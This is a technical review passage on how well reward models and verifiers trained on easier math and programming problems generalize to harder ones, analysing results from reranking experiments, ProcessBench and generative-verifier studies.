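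Best-of-n works much better when the evaluator is larger than the generator. With the 34B OPRM, best-of-n raises the 7B generator's accuracy from about 37.1% to 44.3%, and weighted voting raises it to 46.3%, nearly matching majority voting with the 34B generator. Using a larger evaluator instead of a larger generator could save computing power, since a model can score a finished solution in one pass but has to write a new one token by token.

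A small evaluator is still useful for a large generator, provided that its scores are used in weighted voting. The 7B OPRM adds about 4 points to the 34B generator, compared with about 6 from the 34B OPRM. This is encouraging for supervising strong models with weaker ones, although the two Llemma models differ only about fivefold in size and have similar training.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different kind of evaluator, which learns its reward from expert demonstrations. Picking the highest-scoring solution (best-of-n) worked best with very few samples, majority voting improved as the number grew, and voting weighted by reward did best overall. The largest pool had only 16 solutions. In Sun and colleagues' 7B experiments, best-of-n also led majority voting up to 16 solutions and fell behind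 from 32 onward. The 2025 experiments didn't restrict training to easy problems, so they support weighted voting as a method but aren't further evidence of transfer. In those experiments, best-of-16 also beat a random choice from the same solutions in 26 of 27 settings, though random choice is a much weaker baseline than majority voting.

### Differences between subjects

Sun and colleagues report that their OPRMs generalize best in algebra, intermediate algebra and precalculus, and worst in counting and probability. The table gives the approximate change in accuracy from majority voting to weighted voting, with 1,024 solutions per problem.

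| Subject | Problems in MATH500 | Change, 7B pair (points) | Change, 34B pair (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 124 | +6.5 | +8.9 |
| Intermediate algebra | 97 | +1.9 | +8.0 |
| Prealgebra | 82 | +3.2 | +3.8 |
| Number theory | 62 | +10.5 | +1.2 |
| Precalculus | 56 | +11.5 | +4.1 |
| Geometry | 41 | +13.3 | +8.0 |
| Counting and probability | 38 | −7.6 | +4.3 |

Counting and probability is the only subject in which the 7B evaluator lowers accuracy, from about 32.5% to 24.9%. This may be because people and models often miss a case when counting, as in the example with Alice's and Bob's bags, where every written step looks reasonable. An evaluator that has learned to spot bad steps would find none to mark down.

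But the evidence for this is weak. The fall is about three problems out of 38, and the 34B pair gains about 4 points in the same subject. Intermediate algebra is on Sun and colleagues' list even though it gains very little in the 7B pair. The largest gain in that pair is in geometry, which they don't list. The three listed subjects are the ones in which the 34B pair's best-of-n also beats majority voting, which may be why they stood out. The breakdown also combines easy and hard problems, so a large gain in a subject could come from its easy problems rather than from transfer. Algebra is the best supported of the three because it has the most problems and gains at both model sizes.

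### Programming problems

To test whether the approach works outside mathematics, Sun and colleagues repeated it on APPS, a collection of programming problems sorted into introductory, interview and competition levels. They treated the introductory problems as the easy ones. They used Code Llama, the model that Llemma started from, as the generator and trained an ORM of the same size on programs for introductory problems. The test set had 500 problems, of which 100 were introductory, 300 interview and 100 competition.

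The experiment used best-of-n because voting doesn't work for programs. The table below gives the number of problems solved with the 34B models, calculated from the published percentages. These are for strict accuracy, which requires a program to pass all of a problem's tests.

| Method | Introductory (of 100) | Interview (of 300) | Competition (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, generator trained on all levels | 22 | 15 | 2 |
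| Greedy, easy-trained generator | 21 | 18 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 with easy-trained ORM | 24 | 26 | 1 |
| Best-of-16 with easy-trained ORM | 30 | 32 | 3 |
| At least one of 16 programs correct | 44 | 55 | 8 |

On interview problems, strict accuracy rises from 6.0% with greedy decoding to 10.7% with best-of-16. The gain of 14 problems is substantial from such a low start and probably isn't just luck. The interview problems are also the better test of ranking, because the pool contained a correct program for 55 of them and the ORM ranked one first for 32, compared with about 16 expected from picking a program at random.

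On competition problems, the rise from 1.0% to 3.0% is two more problems out of 100, which is too few to support a conclusion. Only eight competition problems had a correct program among the 16 samples, so even a perfect evaluator could have reached only 8%. The average share of tests passed, which gives credit for partly working programs, doesn't support a conclusion either. It is 8.5% with greedy decoding, 10.5% with best-of-4 and 10.0% with best-of-16, while the generator trained on all levels passes 11.3% without any reranking.

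The 7B results look similar. Switching from greedy decoding to best-of-16 raises the number of interview problems solved from 9 to 15, and the number of competition problems solved from 0 to 3. Sun and colleagues call the improvement on both harder levels significant, but only the interview results provide much support for this.

The programming experiment also has a weaker baseline than the MATH experiment. On MATH, reranking is compared with majority voting, which also benefits from using many samples, but best-of-16 on APPS is compared only with greedy decoding. Part of the improvement on APPS could therefore come from an ORM that only learned to reject programs that are incomplete or misread the input format. That would be useful, but it would be a more modest kind of transfer than recognising a wrong algorithm.

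### Rerankers since 2024

There doesn't seem to be a published repeat of this experiment with a base model from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025), which trains a small reward model to rerank solutions from several open models. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, which compares a right solution with a wrong one. If the two have scores s(right) and s(wrong), the loss is

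pairwise loss = −log σ(s(right) − s(wrong)),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss gets smaller as the right solution's score rises above the wrong one's. Only the difference between the scores matters, which suits reranking, since best-of-n also uses nothing but the order of the scores.

This reward model was trained on solutions to the GSM8K and MATH training problems. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* tests it on other exams, including the 2024 AIME, an American invitational competition that is harder than most of MATH. Accuracy improved as the number of sampled solutions grew. But the MATH training problems include levels 4 and 5, and many of them come from earlier competitions of the same kind, so the model's training included labels for hard problems. The test therefore measures transfer to new exams, some of them harder, but not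 how well an evaluator trained only on labels for easy problems would perform.

A repeat today would also need harder test problems, since the 1.7B model that Agnihotri and Kapoor started from already scores about 20 points higher on MATH500 than Llemma 34B did with 1,024 solutions and an evaluator. The easy set could perhaps be all of MATH, and the hard set olympiad problems.

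## Tests of whether the reward models recognise wrong steps and wrong answers

Reranking tests an evaluator only indirectly, because the evaluator's scores can improve a vote even if it rarely finds the mistake in a wrong solution. A more direct test is to have the evaluator judge steps or solutions that are already labelled and count how often its judgements match the labels.

### Accuracy on balanced sets

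Sun and colleagues ran two tests on their 7B evaluators trained on PRM800K. The first used steps from the PRM800K test data, half of them right and half wrong. The second used their own 7B generator's solutions to MATH500 problems, half with the right final answer and half with a wrong one. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

| Evaluator | Steps judged correctly (%) | Solutions judged correctly (%) |
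|---|---|---|
| ORM | 64.3 | 71.7 |
| PRM | 80.4 | 63.5 |
| OPRM | 79.8 | 74.4 |

The published table labels both of its first two rows "ORM". The second is evidently the PRM, because the text describes the PRM as much better than the ORM at judging steps.

The PRM scores 16 points higher than the ORM on steps but 8 points lower on whole solutions, so each does better on the kind of label it was trained on. The PRM's lower score on solutions may explain why it was not a better reranker than the ORM. The OPRM nearly matches the PRM on steps and beats the ORM on solutions, which is consistent with its lead in the reranking experiments.

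The OPRM's accuracy of 74.4% is too low to rely on its classification of a single solution to a hard problem. The 7B generator solves only 12.2% of the hard problems in one attempt. If the OPRM correctly classified 74.4% of right solutions and the same share of wrong ones, only about 29% of the solutions it classified as right would be right.

These tests also combine easy and hard problems, which could inflate the evaluators' scores. With one attempt per problem, the generator produced 99 right solutions, 67 of them to easy problems, and 401 wrong ones, 230 of them to hard problems. An evaluator that accepted every solution to an easy problem and rejected every solution to a hard one would score about 62.5% on a sample with equal numbers of these right and wrong solutions, close to the PRM's 63.5%. Balancing right and wrong solutions within each problem would remove this shortcut, but Sun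 and colleagues seem to have balanced only the set as a whole.

### Why an outcome reward model may learn to judge steps

Sun and colleagues also compared the predictions of an ORM and a PRM, both built on Llemma 7B. With both PRM800K and MetaMath, the ORM agreed with the PRM more often than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues had found a similar pattern on GSM8K.

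The explanation in both papers is that an ORM can learn to recognise sound steps more easily than it can learn to work out the answer internally. This would help the ORM transfer to harder problems. A 7B model has little chance of solving a level 5 problem in a single pass, but it may still detect an incorrectly expanded bracket.

However, two models with the same base might also agree because they make the same mistakes, such as overrating fluently written solutions. The ORM's 64.3% on human-labelled steps suggests that it learned only part of what the PRM learned.

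Some of that shortfall may come from how the test uses the ORM's scores. Partway through a solution, an ORM's score is a forecast of the final result, so a good first step can score low if the generator usually gets the problem wrong. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) judges each step by the change in score from the end of the previous step to the end of the current one, so that a low forecast at the start doesn't count against every later step.

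### ProcessBench

ProcessBench (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used test of error detection. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four datasets, with 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two datasets consist largely of olympiad-level problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Half of the solutions from each dataset reach the right final answer.

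The evaluator must name the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count because their correctness is debatable. If a solution finds x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but starts from a wrong value.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics. Three marked each solution, and up to two more joined if the three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed, which contributed to an overall discard rate of about 30%. The annotators could see a reference solution because they hesitated over the harder problems without one.

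The score, called F1, combines two accuracies. A(flawed) is the share of flawed solutions in which the evaluator names exactly the right step, and A(correct) is the share of fully correct solutions that it accepts. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × A(flawed) × A(correct) / (A(flawed) + A(correct))

This F1 differs from the usual one, which combines precision and recall. An evaluator that accepts everything gets an F1 of 0, because it finds no errors. Random guessing also scores badly, since a solution with seven steps has eight possible verdicts. An F1 of 50 is therefore much better than chance, unlike an accuracy of 50% in the balanced tests.

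| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The first two evaluators are PRMs that other groups released. Zheng and colleagues trained the third on PRM800K's human labels. The fourth, o1-mini, is a general OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering and was simply asked to find the error. All four do worse on the olympiad problems than on GSM8K. Skywork-PRM-7B's score falls by 50 points between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, and o1-mini's by 11.

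This is a different kind of transfer from the one Sun and colleagues studied. Most open PRMs of the time were trained on GSM8K and MATH, including MATH levels 4 and 5, which Sun and colleagues call hard. The test is whether these PRMs generalise from that data to harder olympiad problems, so a poor result doesn't show that an evaluator trained on levels 1 to 3 would fail at level 5.

### Better labels

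One possible cause of the decline is how most open PRMs got their labels. The method from *Math-Shepherd* judges a step by whether a model can still reach the right answer from it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with two others, using the same 7B base model. Alibaba's Qwen team produced both this study and ProcessBench.

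| Source of step labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Sampled continuations (the team's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| A 72B language model as judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

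The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. The model trained on labels from sampled continuations scores 13 points higher than the other on GSM8K but 20 points lower on OlympiadBench. A reward model can therefore do well on easy problems and still fail on harder ones. The model trained on PRM800K's human labels does best on the three harder datasets, even though those labels cover only MATH problems and far fewer solutions. PRM800K's solutions also differ from those in the middle rows, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

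Labels from sampled continuations are misleading when a right answer follows a wrong step, which happens more often on harder problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, ProcessBench's annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Final answers are therefore a much more reliable guide to sound reasoning on easy problems, which is one reason to collect labels on them.

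Zhang, Zheng and colleagues address this by keeping a solution only if the sampled continuations and the judge model place the first error at the same step. This removes about 60% of the 860,000 solutions, and a PRM trained on the rest does about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. A 7B PRM trained on a larger dataset filtered in this way scores 82.4, 77.6, 67.5 and 66.3 on the four datasets, in the order of the table, and the 72B version scores 87.3, 80.6, 74.3 and 71.1. The training questions came from a collection of about 500,000 with known answers, so these scores do not measure how well a PRM would do if trained only on labels for easy problems.

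The ranking changed when the same evaluators chose among eight solutions per problem. The PRM trained on the team's sampled continuations did best, one point ahead of the PRM trained on human labels. A PRM should give a lower score to a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step, but best-of-n counts this as a failure if the PRM then picks a solution with a wrong answer.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also found that several PRMs, including those from *Math-Shepherd* and Skywork, give their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. Since the last step usually states the answer, these models seem to have drifted towards judging outcomes. Conversely, the team's 72B ORM wasn't trained to judge steps, but its average F1 of 38.9 on ProcessBench is higher than that of several 7B and 8B PRMs. This supports the idea that an ORM learns about steps, though a model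 of that size has other advantages.

### Training on MATH alone

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) still uses sampled continuations but turns them into labels differently. Its method, EpicPRM, divides the chance of reaching the right answer after a step by the chance at the start of the problem, then labels the step using a cutoff of 0.5. If the chance was 10% at the start and is 8% after the step, the ratio is 0.8 and the step counts as correct. If the chance drops to 2%, the ratio is 0.2 and the step counts as wrong. A sound step in a hard problem can therefore get a positive label even when the chance of success is low. The actual calculation also weights each continuation by its probability under the model.

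The resulting dataset has 50,000 labelled steps, all from MATH problems. The table compares it with two larger datasets, each used to train the same 1.5B base model.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpicPRM | 55.6 | 36.1 | 20.2 | 30.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 48.9 | 34.1 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| PRM800K | 34.0 | 55.3 | 34.2 | 41.0 |

The model trained on EpicPRM beats the one trained on the much larger Math-Shepherd dataset on every test set, with the largest gap on the olympiad problems. Sun, Du and colleagues describe this as strong generalization from easier to harder problems, because their model also beats Skywork's 1.5B PRM on both olympiad datasets. Its lead over Skywork's model on OlympiadBench is less than a point, however. Their training questions follow a ratio of 1:1:1:2:2 across the five difficulty levels, so 57% come from levels 4 and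 5, and the results are weak evidence about training on easy problems (levels 1 to 3).

More surprisingly, the PRM800K model does worse on GSM8K, which has the easiest problems, than on Omni-MATH, which has some of the hardest. PRM800K contains no GSM8K problems, so unfamiliar text may matter as much as difficulty. The other evaluators' drop from GSM8K to the olympiad sets therefore doesn't measure difficulty alone either.

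### Retrieving similar problems

*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* attributes the decline to two kinds of mismatch with the training data. The questions differ, and so do the steps, because each language model solves problems differently. For a PRM trained on GPT-4's solutions, a small Qwen model's solutions may be unlike the training data even when the question is easy.

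RetrievalPRM looks up questions with similar wording and adds them to the prompt with their labelled solutions. It then searches the solutions to similar questions for steps that resemble the one under review. The 7B model was trained on PRM800K, and it retrieves examples from both PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's data.

| Version of RetrievalPRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
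| With retrieval | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| Without retrieval | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 |

The paper reports that its model's advantage over other PRMs grows with dataset difficulty. Adding retrieval to the same model, however, helps most on GSM8K, with a gain of 9 points. This makes sense if retrieval mainly supplies familiar examples, since GSM8K problems are missing from PRM800K but present in the lookup collection. The gains of 4.4 and 6.4 points on the olympiad datasets are still useful and required no olympiad labels. But the lookup collection includes MATH problems from every level, and the paper acknowledges that problems with similar wording may not involve similar mathematics.

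### Scores in 2026

*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest scores for a PRM published in 2026. Its 14B model reaches 74.7 on GSM8K, 79.3 on MATH, 73.9 on OlympiadBench and 75.3 on Omni-MATH, so the decline from easier to harder problems has almost disappeared. When judging a step, the model takes as input the whole solution, including later steps, and its own verdicts on earlier steps. Later steps can show whether an odd-looking step was a mistake or a useful detour. In the paper's analysis, adding them reduced the share of cases in which the model named the wrong step as the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%.

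GPRM's average of 75.8 is still below the 78.3 of the Qwen team's 72B PRM from 2025 and the 87.9 of o1-mini, both older models. GPRM also learned from a stronger model's written analyses of steps, which gave it much more detailed supervision than right and wrong labels.

Other work also shows that the labels matter. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses a different automatic labelling method, which outperforms labels from sampled continuations on all four datasets. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the Qwen team's PRM, trained with large-scale step supervision, is still the strongest overall, while a PRM trained on pseudo-labels has a very low F1.

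### Harder errors or poor transfer

The decline on olympiad problems may occur because the errors are harder for any evaluator to find, or because the evaluators learned things from GSM8K and MATH that don't carry over. ProcessBench provides evidence for both explanations.

Even the annotators disagreed more often on the harder problems. The first three agreed on 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. About a third of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions reach the right final answer, against 3% for GSM8K, so a wrong answer indicates an error less often. Zheng and colleagues also left their weakest generators out of the olympiad datasets, which probably removed some of the more obvious mistakes. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a language model used as a judge also finds a smaller share of the errors on harder datasets.

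Solutions to olympiad problems are also longer, which would lower an evaluator's F1 even if it judged individual steps just as well. For example, an evaluator that accepts each correct step 95% of the time, independently of the others, accepts 77% of correct five-step solutions but only 63% of correct nine-step ones.

Much of the weaker PRMs' failure comes from their training. On Omni-MATH, PRMs built from the same 7B Qwen model score from 7.7 to 66.3 depending on their training data, so a model of this size can evidently find many of the errors. Harder errors can't explain these differences, because the PRMs are judging the same solutions. A badly chosen cutoff between right and wrong steps isn't the main problem either. Zheng and colleagues set Skywork-PRM-7B's cutoff on GSM8K, and choosing the best cutoff for each dataset raised its score only from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from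 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH.

Correct solutions help distinguish between the explanations because they contain no errors. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions that each evaluator accepts. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues include Llemma-PRM800K-7B, a PRM from Sun and colleagues, in their comparison, but it is unclear whether this is the version trained only on levels 1 to 3.

| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
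|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.9 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 95.3 | 90.1 | 87.3 | 86.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 82.9 | 69.2 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | 71.0 | 47.8 | 25.1 | 31.5 |

The Llemma PRM rejects three quarters of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. Length explains only part of this, because the model would still accept about 56% of them if it wrongly flagged steps at the same rate as on GSM8K. The rest looks like poor transfer, with the model marking unfamiliar but correct steps as errors. By contrast, its accuracy on flawed solutions hardly changes, from 36.7% on GSM8K to 33.1% on OlympiadBench and 35.4% on Omni-MATH. That accuracy may be partly luck, because many errors come early in a solution and an evaluator that flags steps too readily will sometimes flag the right one.

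Its overall F1 scores are 48.4, 43.1, 28.5 and 33.4. These are poor, but such an evaluator could still help with reranking, which only compares solutions to the same problem.

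## Verifiers trained on grade-school problems and tested on competition problems

The evaluators described so far mostly score a solution in a single pass, so they cannot redo a calculation. A generative verifier can write out a check of the solution before it gives a verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained such verifiers on GSM8K alone and tested them on MATH. The difference in difficulty is larger than between MATH levels 1–3 and levels 4–5, because GSM8K needs little beyond basic arithmetic. Their main baseline was an ORM trained on the same problems. They call it a discriminative verifier because it only outputs a score.

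### The score and the written check

The simplest generative verifier has no scalar head. It reads the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability that it gives to "Yes" as the next token:

direct score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, question)

Training raises the probability of "Yes" after right solutions and of "No" after wrong ones. This change alone achieves little, since the direct version did about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better. The larger gains come from a second version, which first follows the instruction "Let's verify step by step" and writes a check. The question comes after the check, so the verdict can depend on what the check found:

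score from one check = P("Yes" | problem, solution, instruction, check, question)

A check can contain mistakes of its own. The verifier therefore writes K different checks of the same solution and averages the results:

final score = (1/K) Σₖ P("Yes" | problem, solution, instruction, checkₖ, question), with k running from 1 to K.

Zhang and colleagues use 32 checks unless they state otherwise. If each check ends in a nearly certain verdict, the final score is roughly the share of checks that accept the solution.

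One of their GSM8K examples shows how a check can catch an error. Two streaming services normally cost $10 a month each, and a customer who bundles them saves 20%. The solution takes 80% of $10 and gets $8 for the bundle. The discriminative verifier scored this solution above 0.99, perhaps because the arithmetic is right and the only mistake is overlooking the word "each". The generative verifier recalculated the price as $16 in its check, marked the step wrong and gave the solution a final score of 0.0015.

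The same model also learns to solve problems. Its loss adds a term for writing correct solutions:

loss = L(checks and verdicts) + λ × L(correct solutions)

L is the usual next-token loss, and λ, which was 1/4 for GSM8K, sets the weight given to the solutions. Learning to solve problems improved the verifiers on every task, although too large a λ made them worse.

### Checks written with a solution in view

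The verifier learns from example checks written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the Google model that also wrote the solutions. Its unaided checks were often poor, and keeping only those with the right verdict still leaves some poor ones, because a guess is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave Gemini a reference solution to compare against, which makes mistakes easier to find. The reference could be any model-written solution that reached the correct answer.

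They kept a check only if its verdict matched the known label, and dropped all of a solution's checks unless more than half matched. They then removed the reference solution from the training examples, so the verifier learned to write the check from the problem and the proposed solution alone, as it must at test time. Many of its checks still contain lines headed "Expected Answer", the phrase that introduced the reference solution in the prompt. The verifier has to fill in those lines itself, so in effect it has learned to work out what each step should have been and compare it with the step given.

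The training set covered about 7,200 GSM8K problems, with up to 16 right and 16 wrong solutions to each. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model than the Gemma models that became verifiers, wrote all the checks of these solutions. The verifiers therefore learned from a stronger model's explanations as well as from labels marking solutions right or wrong.

### Longer word lists

Two artificial tasks test the method with error-free checks, which a short program can generate. One is to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "Noah Paul Elisha Rebecca" gives "hlaa". The other is to sort words alphabetically. The verifiers, built on Gemma 2B, were trained on lists of two to four words and tested on lists of six words for the letter task and five for sorting.

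Choosing answers with the generative verifier raised average accuracy on the two tasks from 5% to 45.3%, nearly the upper limit set by pass@n. The generative verifier beat the discriminative one by a wide margin.

These tasks fit the argument that a hard problem consists of many easy steps. Checking a sorted list means confirming that all the original words are there and then that each neighbouring pair is in order. A longer list requires more of these steps but no new kind of step. A written check can go through them one at a time, while a discriminative verifier has to handle them all in one pass. The result is good evidence that written checks extend to longer solutions, but it doesn't show what happens when a harder problem needs a step that the training problems never contained.

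### From GSM8K to MATH and MMLU

MATH does need such steps. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 solutions to every problem in MATH500, and a Gemma-2 9B verifier trained only on GSM8K chose one of them. Accuracy rose from 28% with a single solution to 44.6%. On GSM8K itself, the same kind of verifier raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4%. Only the verifier's labels were restricted to easy problems, whereas Sun and colleagues' generators had also learned only from solutions to easy problems.

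Best-of-n with the generative verifier beat majority voting as well as a single solution, which is a low baseline here, as it was in the programming experiment. Weighted voting also beat majority voting, and needed 2.5 times fewer solutions with the generative verifier's scores than with the discriminative verifier's.

The discriminative verifier also transferred to MATH, but less well. The generative verifier needed only five solutions per problem to match the discriminative verifier's best-of-32 accuracy. Exact scores are available for both verifiers, again trained only on GSM8K, on the mathematics subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that runs from school to university level.

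| MMLU subject | One solution (%) | Discriminative verifier (%) | Generative verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Either verifier provides most of the improvement over a single solution. In abstract algebra, the discriminative verifier gains 12.1 points, and the generative verifier's written checks add another 3.5. Zhang and colleagues note that the generative verifier's lead grows from 0.5 points to 3.5 as the subjects get harder, but the two hardest subjects have only 100 test questions each, so the lead there is three or four questions. The comparison also leaves out majority voting, which might have produced much of the gain on questions with four options.

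On MATH, they report that the generative verifier beats the discriminative one at every difficulty level and does especially well in prealgebra, algebra and precalculus. Both verifiers learned from the same easy problems, so this is evidence that writing out the checks helps at every level. The comparison doesn't measure how much either verifier gains over majority voting at level 5.

### An algebra error in a MATH problem

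One MATH problem describes a line by x = 8 + 2t and y = −1 + 3t and asks for it in the form y = mx + b. The solution starts correctly, with t = (x − 8)/2, and substitutes this into the second equation:

y = −1 + 3(x − 8)/2

It then simplifies the right-hand side to 3x/2 − 23/2. But 3(x − 8)/2 is 3x/2 − 12, so the result should be

y = 3x/2 − 13.

The point at t = 0 confirms this, since x = 8 and y = −1 fit the correct equation (12 − 13 = −1) but not the solution's (12 − 11.5 = 0.5).

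The discriminative verifier gave the wrong solution a score of 0.827. In the published check, the generative verifier accepts the first two steps, expands the bracket in the third, gets 3x/2 − 13 and rejects the solution. But its final score for the solution was 0.438. If nearly every check ended in a confident verdict, about 14 of the 32 accepted the wrong answer, so the verifier found the algebra error in only a little over half of its attempts. In the streaming example, almost none of the checks accepted the wrong answer. A score of 0.438 may be low enough for reranking if the right solutions score higher, but it is a weak basis for rejecting a single solution.

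Another solution claims that √53 = √49 + √4 = 9. The check correctly rejects it, but for the false reason that "√53 is a prime number" (53 is prime). In a third example, the solution simplifies √(2.5² − 0.7²) to 2.5 − 0.7. The discriminative verifier scores it 0.9993, while the check squares the numbers, takes the root of 5.76 and gets 2.4 instead of 1.8. All three examples were chosen to show the method working, so they don't show how often it works.

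### Later reasoning verifiers on harder problems

Written checks are expensive. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured the cost for a generator and verifier of the same size. If the generator writes S solutions, the verifier writes V checks of each, and a check is c times as long as a solution, then

cost = S × (1 + cV),

in units of one solution. With 32 checks, each twice as long as a solution, every checked solution costs as much as 65 unchecked ones. Using five solutions instead of 32 therefore doesn't save computing power if the five need 32 checks each.

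A Llama-3.1-8B verifier was trained to write checks of solutions to MATH problems, using examples from GPT-4o, and tested on the 2024 AIME. Best-of-n with the verifier was nearly twice as accurate as majority voting but used 256 times as much compute. Majority voting was better at small compute budgets. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, and 8B models of that generation solve few of them, so the difference may be only a handful of problems. On MATH itself, the relative gain over majority voting reached 30% for level 5, the hardest, and was smaller for level 1, the easiest, although this verifier had trained on problems from all levels.

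By 2025, developers could also start from models that already reasoned at length before answering. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such models on just 1,000 written checks of PRM800K solutions. They kept only checks that matched the human label on every step, and these used about 8,000 step labels in total. For comparison, they trained discriminative PRMs from the same base models on all 712,000 step labels in the PRM800K training data.

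The 14B version of ThinkPRM beat its discriminative counterpart by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. On 200 of the Omni-MATH solutions, the lead reached 15 points when ThinkPRM was made to recheck its work. It also led in best-of-n selection on the 2024 AIME. On 86 graduate-level physics questions with 32 solutions each, it led by 8 points, and the discriminative PRM's accuracy dropped sharply. On 100 MATH500 problems, most of ThinkPRM's advantage was at levels 3 to 5. PRM800K includes hard MATH problems, so this is transfer from competition problems to olympiad problems and physics, not from easy labels alone. *Generative Verifiers* has a more restrictive training set than ThinkPRM.

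Sareen, Moss and colleagues trained one model on MATH as both solver and verifier.

*Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) reports better results than ordinary reinforcement learning on MATH², a set of much harder problems that each combine two skills from MATH. On graduate-level physics questions, its method led by more than 10 points with 512 solutions per problem. But training the model to solve and verify together also made it a better solver, so these leads don't show how much the verifier contributed.

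Shi and Jin (2025) trained a verifier, Heimdall, by reinforcement learning on competition problems, rewarding it with 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They left out problems that the solver always or never got right, for the same reason that Sun and colleagues balanced right and wrong solutions. Heimdall correctly judged 96.0% of solutions to the 2025 AIME by majority vote over many checks. The AIME resembles its training problems, so the more relevant test is ten olympiad proofs, a type of problem not included in its training. Experts agreed with nine of its ten verdicts, but eight of the proofs were wrong, so a verifier that rejected every proof would have scored eight.

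*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a cycle in which a proof verifier uses extra computing power to label new proofs that are hard to judge, then trains on those labels. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Because the verifier gets labels for hard problems without people supplying them, this result does not show how well a verifier trained only on easy labels would perform.

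### What comes from the labels and what from the base model

GSM8K contains no precalculus or abstract algebra, so a verifier that helps with these subjects must draw on its pretraining. Gemma models had already learned some competition mathematics. According to *Gemma* (2024), the first 7B model solved 24.3% of MATH problems with four worked examples in the prompt, and the 2B model solved 11.8%. When Zhang and colleagues trained 2B, 7B and 9B verifiers on the same GSM8K data, the larger ones did better on MATH, a difference that must come from the base models.

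Training the verifier still matters. Gemini 1.0 Pro, when simply asked to judge solutions, was a worse verifier than the smaller Gemma models trained on GSM8K, even with 32 checks per solution. The MATH comparison doesn't include Gemma-2 9B without verifier training, which would be a cleaner control. Singhi and colleagues made this kind of comparison with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, and the fine-tuned verifier matched the accuracy of the untuned one with as little as one-sixteenth of the computing power.

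Khalifa and colleagues looked at why untrained models do badly and found that many of the models' checks had no usable verdict. The model had solved the problem itself instead of judging the solution, repeated itself endlessly or run out of space. Fine-tuning on 1,000 checks largely fixed this and raised the 1.5B model's F1 by more than 70 points on the olympiad parts of ProcessBench. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model olympiad mathematics, so they probably taught it to go through a solution step by step and finish with a clear verdict.

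Labels from a different field can have a similar effect. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) trained PRMs on formal logic and theorem proving, where a program can check every step. The resulting models were better at finding errors in ordinary written mathematics, including olympiad problems. If labels mainly teach a model to use what it already knows, it might learn to do so without labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) contrasts easy-to-hard training with methods that use no correct labels, such as searching for a set of true/false labels that are consistent according to the model.

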